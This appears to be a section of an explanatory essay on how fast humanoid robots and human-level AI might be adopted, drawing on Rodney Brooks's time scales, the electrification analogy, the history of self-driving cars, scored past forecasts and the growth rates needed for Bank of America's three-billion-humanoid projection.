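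General-purpose robots can borrow some solutions from specialised robots. A wide wheeled base stays upright without power, so the robot won't topple after an emergency stop, and it has room for a heavier battery. Brooks expects that humanoids will soon have wheels, and many will have simple two-fingered grippers, but people will still call them humanoids. A wheeled robot couldn't climb stairs, but it could do many different jobs in a warehouse, a hospital or a single-storey home.

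## Historical comparisons: past forecasts and the speed of adoption

Even if engineers make humanoids safe and reliable, companies and families could take decades to adopt them. Forecasters often estimate such delays from how long earlier technologies took to spread. This way, they don't have to judge whether a particular gripper or language model is nearly good enough, but they must decide which earlier technologies are similar.

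### How the choice of cases changes the forecast

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. For example, someone planning a new kitchen could ignore the builder's schedule and ask how long 20 similar kitchens took. If half of them took more than 12 weeks, 12 weeks is a sensible median forecast, which they can adjust if their kitchen is unusual.

Human-level AI has no past cases of success, but a forecaster can still use the number of years without it. Suppose researchers have tried for n years and failed, and the forecaster started with no idea how likely success was in any one year. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that they also fail for the next k years is

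(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

This falls to one half when k equals n + 1. The term "artificial intelligence" dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting from then gives 70 years of failure by 2026, so the odds of success reach even after another 71 years, in 2097. But someone who thinks the serious attempt began in 2012, when deep learning overtook older methods at recognising images, would count 14 years of failure and get 2041.

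By coincidence, these dates are each within a year of the ones AI researchers gave for full automation of labour and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The rule doesn't account for what AI can do, and changing the starting year shifts its result by 56 years.

### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* distinguishes four processes that run at different speeds. Brooks thinks many bad forecasts come from confusing one with another.

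| Process | Time it takes, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Artificial neurons: first model in 1943, modern form by 1960, success in labelling images in 2012 |
| Hype | Sometimes less than a year | Advertisements for AI agents: none on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, then almost everywhere |
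| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux: begun in 1991, adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of continuous use at scale | Home electricity, air travel and shipping containers |

Brooks says that once a method works well in the laboratory, researchers often find a major improvement about every six months. People who see only this stage may expect deployment to go just as fast.

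In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes an idea from his own work that robots took about 30 years to start using in practice. A robot's estimate of its position drifts as it moves. In 1985, Brooks and a group in Toulouse independently proposed that when a robot recognises a place it has visited before, it should correct its map of the whole route. The method now works on a large scale thanks to cheap graphics chips, which chip makers produced in huge numbers because of deep learning. The delay was partly a wait for another industry to supply a component, so it could be shorter for humanoids if the components they need already exist.

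A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles are getting shorter. He called this the "this time is different" mistake and said people had made it about every one of his examples. But he chose the examples himself and didn't count how many technologies spread quickly. For example, about three-quarters of American adults had a smartphone ten years after Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. Even so, that adoption looks slower if it is counted from ordinary mobile phones, which had been spreading since the 1980s.

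### What electrification suggests about AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to affect society gradually, even if its abilities keep improving rapidly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they liken AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

The comparison with electricity comes from the economic historian Paul David (1990), who wrote that an observer in 1900 could have seen electric dynamos everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Factories at the time typically had one steam engine, which drove every machine through a long rotating shaft and leather belts. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which changed little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*,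 says owners took nearly half a century after the dynamo's invention to fully reorganise their factories. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam power took about as long to raise measured productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's development and adoption into four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, early use, and finally changes to organisations and laws. Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology* estimates that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically. Some barriers to adoption are product flaws that a company can fix in one update.

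In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He has since withdrawn the prediction. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Narayanan says nobody seems to have identified an ability at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. That might also help explain why researchers expect AI to be able to do every task decades before it can do every occupation.

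HLMI requires only that the technology exist, so this argument about adoption gives little reason to expect HLMI later. It does give a reason to expect people to keep most of their jobs for years after it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They also decline to describe 2035 or 2045, which makes their view hard to test.

David (1989) also warned that the analogy between computers and dynamos would have many limitations if taken literally. A factory owner in 1900 might have needed a new building, while an office can try AI on the computers it already has. Humanoids are supposed to make rebuilding unnecessary, because they can stand where a worker stood. But a humanoid that replaces a worker in an unchanged factory is rather like the large motor that replaced a steam engine. If the biggest gains again come from rearranging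 the work, much of the benefit may come from specialised machines.

### Self-driving cars since 1987

Self-driving cars are probably the best historical comparison for humanoids, because engineers had to make a learning machine move safely among people. In 1987, Brooks attended a talk where Ernst Dickmanns showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Twenty years later, the American defence research agency DARPA held its Urban Challenge, in which driverless cars had to follow traffic rules in a mock town. Brooks says this was when people began to think such cars might be practical. In 2012, he rode in one of Google's driverless cars, which took him onto a highway and safely back to the office.

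Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and by his count on 1 January 2026, none of those 18 had come true, even late.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless taxi service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service, then closed it in December 2024. Tesla started its service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. That October, its chief executive promised 500 cars by the end of the year. A month later he was talking about doubling the fleet to about 60.

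Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has done much better. Brooks cites an estimate that it had roughly 1,800 cars in five cities in August 2025. By October 2026 it had 4,000 cars and served 15 American cities, according to Ramirez's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* reports that it was completing more than half a million paid rides a week.

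Waymo's safety record is also good. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) covers 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo produced the comparison itself, but the difference is too large over that many miles to be explained by luck.

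### The people behind a driverless car

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants don't steer, but answer questions that the cars send in unclear situations. The car can accept or reject the answer. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

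Brooks counts two more groups of people who help the cars on the road. Customer agents take calls from passengers, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that someone left open.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and they sent so many requests at once that people replied late and stationary cars blocked junctions. A system that needs little human help on average can still need far more than is available when one problem affects many places at the same time.

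Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how often the cars request help. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies in February 2026, and Brooks says people believe it happens every few miles. Waymo's figures allow a rough check. Each week, seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours and the cars drive about four million miles, so there is one hour of assistant time for every 340 miles. If each response took 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, they could respond about once every three miles.

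Brooks could therefore be right, though only if the assistants are very busy. But Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week, so they spend less than two minutes on the average ride. Waymo has removed most of the driver's labour, even counting the people who clean and charge the cars. By comparison, early humanoid deployments often need one person for every one to three robots.

Replacing the driver doesn't make a taxi service cheap, though. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

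### What self-driving cars suggest about humanoids

People who expect humanoids to take decades can cite self-driving cars, which took 38 years to get from Dickmanns's talk to a service in five cities. Driving also looks easier in some ways. Brooks notes that a car has three main controls (steering, power and brakes), while a humanoid has about 80 joints. A household robot must handle most of the objects around it, while a car only has to avoid them.

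Humanoids may take less time than self-driving cars. A driving error at high speed can kill someone, so the cars needed extreme reliability before they could earn money without a driver. A robot that folds towels in a closed laundry room could earn money even if it sometimes dropped a few. Adoption can also be fast once a machine is reliable enough, as it was for Waymo, whose fleet more than doubled in 14 months.

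This projection also depends on the starting date. If a humanoid that can do useful work in one place in 2026 is like Dickmanns's car, another 38 years leads to 2064. But Brooks's students at MIT began building humanoids in 1992, and his 1998 sales pitch was much like the one companies use today. Counting from 1992 leads to 2030. The self-driving comparison is convincing evidence that a good demonstration can come decades before a useful product, but it can't establish how much of that delay has already passed for humanoids.

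The comparison more clearly supports the view that specialised systems will come first. A robotaxi does one job, on roads the company has mapped, and it still took nearly four decades to develop.

### Forecasts that came too early or too late

Past failures to forecast human-level AI can't show that the next forecast will fail too, because until something happens for the first time, every forecast that it would have happened by now is wrong. People who doubt today's forecasts often cite Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

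In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed resembled those whose dates had not yet passed. Forecasters may favour a date about 20 years away because it is close enough to be interesting but too distant to be checked soon.

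The date for HLMI in the latest AI Impacts survey fits this pattern, since it was 18 years away when researchers answered. But the date has moved earlier across surveys, and it would have moved later if researchers were just repeating that HLMI was 20 years off.

Brooks is one of the few forecasters who publish dated predictions and later score them. He made dozens of predictions in January 2018 and scored them again in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He concludes that he was mostly right and, where he was wrong, usually too optimistic. For example, he had expected frequent tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, but the two companies that offered them have paused them.

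Brooks's record is good, but he mostly predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. A prediction that electric cars won't reach 30% of American sales before 2027 is correct if they get there in 2027, in 2060 or never. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so Brooks was right that it would not happen before 2027, but his date was not close to the real one. Predictions of this kind are useful for identifying hype but give little indication of when something will arrive.

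Brooks also has to judge whether a forecast has come true. In 2018 he said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this, but he doesn't think it meets the description, because people help the cars and the cars don't always stop where the passenger asked. A passenger might reasonably decide that it does, which would make his forecast about eight years too pessimistic.

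He may have been too quick to mark another prediction correct, that driverless taxis won't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. For this prediction, he counts services like Waymo's. He marked it correct in mid-2026 because he expected Waymo to reach ten cities that year and didn't think it would grow fivefold in 2027. But Waymo was in 15 by September, so it would have to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50. That is still unlikely, but Waymo had just grown by about that much.

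Sceptics have also been wrong about humanoids. The State of AI report, an annual review of the field, predicted that investment in humanoids would fade because companies would struggle to find paying customers. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. One company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times what it was 19 months earlier.

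The report's team say their doubts about customers may still prove right. They wrongly assumed that investors would wait for evidence that humanoids were useful. A $39 billion valuation reflects investors' hopes and is very weak evidence of what the robots can do.

Forecasters have had some success predicting AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like was "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. One essay is a small sample, but Hinton and the State of AI team made a similar mistake when they assumed that hospitals and investors would respond directly to what the technology could do.

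### The growth needed for three billion humanoids

Bank of America expects three billion humanoids to exist in 2060. Counts for 2025 range from about 13,000 to more than 18,000 made or shipped that year. Starting from 13,000, the number would have to grow by

(3,000,000,000 / 13,000)^(1/35) − 1 ≈ 42%

a year for 35 years. This compares one year's robots with a whole fleet, but the starting number hardly matters. If twice as many humanoids already existed, the rate would still be nearly 40%.

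Brooks calls SpaceX's growth "phenomenal" and says he didn't foresee it. The cumulative number of Falcon 9 launches, including those of the three-booster version, rose from 46 to 593 in eight years. He considers that growth rate, 38% a year, very high for any complex technology. The table compares it with other rates.

| What grew, or would have to grow | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 2018 to 2025 | Just over 10% |
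| Total Falcon launches | 2017 to 2025 | 38% |
| Waymo's fleet | August 2025 to October 2026 | About 95% |
| Humanoids, to reach three billion | 2025 to 2060 | 42% |
| Humanoids, if Bank of America is right about 2030 | 2030 to 2060 | 27% |

The last row starts from about 2.4 million humanoids by the end of 2030, the total implied by the bank's shipment forecasts. If the industry gets that far, the growth required over the following 30 years is slower than SpaceX's. Much of the difficulty is therefore in the next few years, when the total would have to grow about a hundredfold.

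High growth is also much easier from a small base. Waymo reportedly aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. It added about 1,000 between February and October 2026, and would have to add four times as many in the last ten weeks of the year to meet the first target. It has borrowed $5 billion to help with the expansion, but it also has to find depots, staff and permission to operate.

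Growth of about 40% a year has lasted for decades before. For roughly half a century, the number of transistors on a leading computer chip doubled about every two years, which is 41% a year. But engineers achieved this largely by making transistors smaller. Robot makers can't rely on the same method, because a robot that works in a kitchen has to be tall enough to reach the shelves.

A shortage of materials probably wouldn't prevent it, though. Three billion 60-kilogram robots would weigh 180 million tonnes, about 8% of the weight of the world's 1.5 billion cars, assuming 1.5 tonnes per car. If each robot lasted ten years, factories would have to make 300 million a year to maintain the fleet. Phone makers already sell more than a billion smartphones a year, although a phone has far fewer moving parts to wear out.

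A government could also pay for much faster production. Brooks mentions that Germany launched 3,172 armed V-2 rockets in the last eight months of the Second World War in Europe, more than five times the number of Falcon 9 launches up to the end of 2025. He adds that unexpected events usually delay new technology, and that war is the main exception. Germany didn't need paying customers or reusable rockets.

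So the three billion figure is possible, but only if growth that is rare for physical products continues for longer than it has in almost any precedent. Brooks cites a far less plausible forecast by a chief executive, that humanoids would be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, more than five times Bank of America's worldwide total.

### Whether robots could spread like ChatGPT

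People who expect fast adoption often reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is misleading because the usual chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. They add that many of the first users were just curious, and that ChatGPT apparently had only about 200 million users a year later. But by October 2025, OpenAI was reporting more than 800 million weekly users.

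ChatGPT spread quickly because people already had phones, computers and internet connections, which had taken decades to become common. Makers of humanoid robots have to build a machine for each customer, and someone then has to deliver, charge and repair it.

Waymo is somewhere in between. After the power cut in San Francisco, it began sending every car an update to better handle traffic lights that have lost power, so one improvement could reach the whole fleet at once. But each additional car has to be built in a factory. Waymo can rely on established car makers such as Hyundai and Geely, while most humanoid makers are still building their supply chains.

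Robot software could spread much faster on the five million industrial robots that factories already have. If it let these robots learn new jobs from a short demonstration, some owners could install it with no other changes, while others would also need cameras, better grippers or a new safety check. The first general-purpose robots to work in large numbers might therefore be ordinary factory arms.
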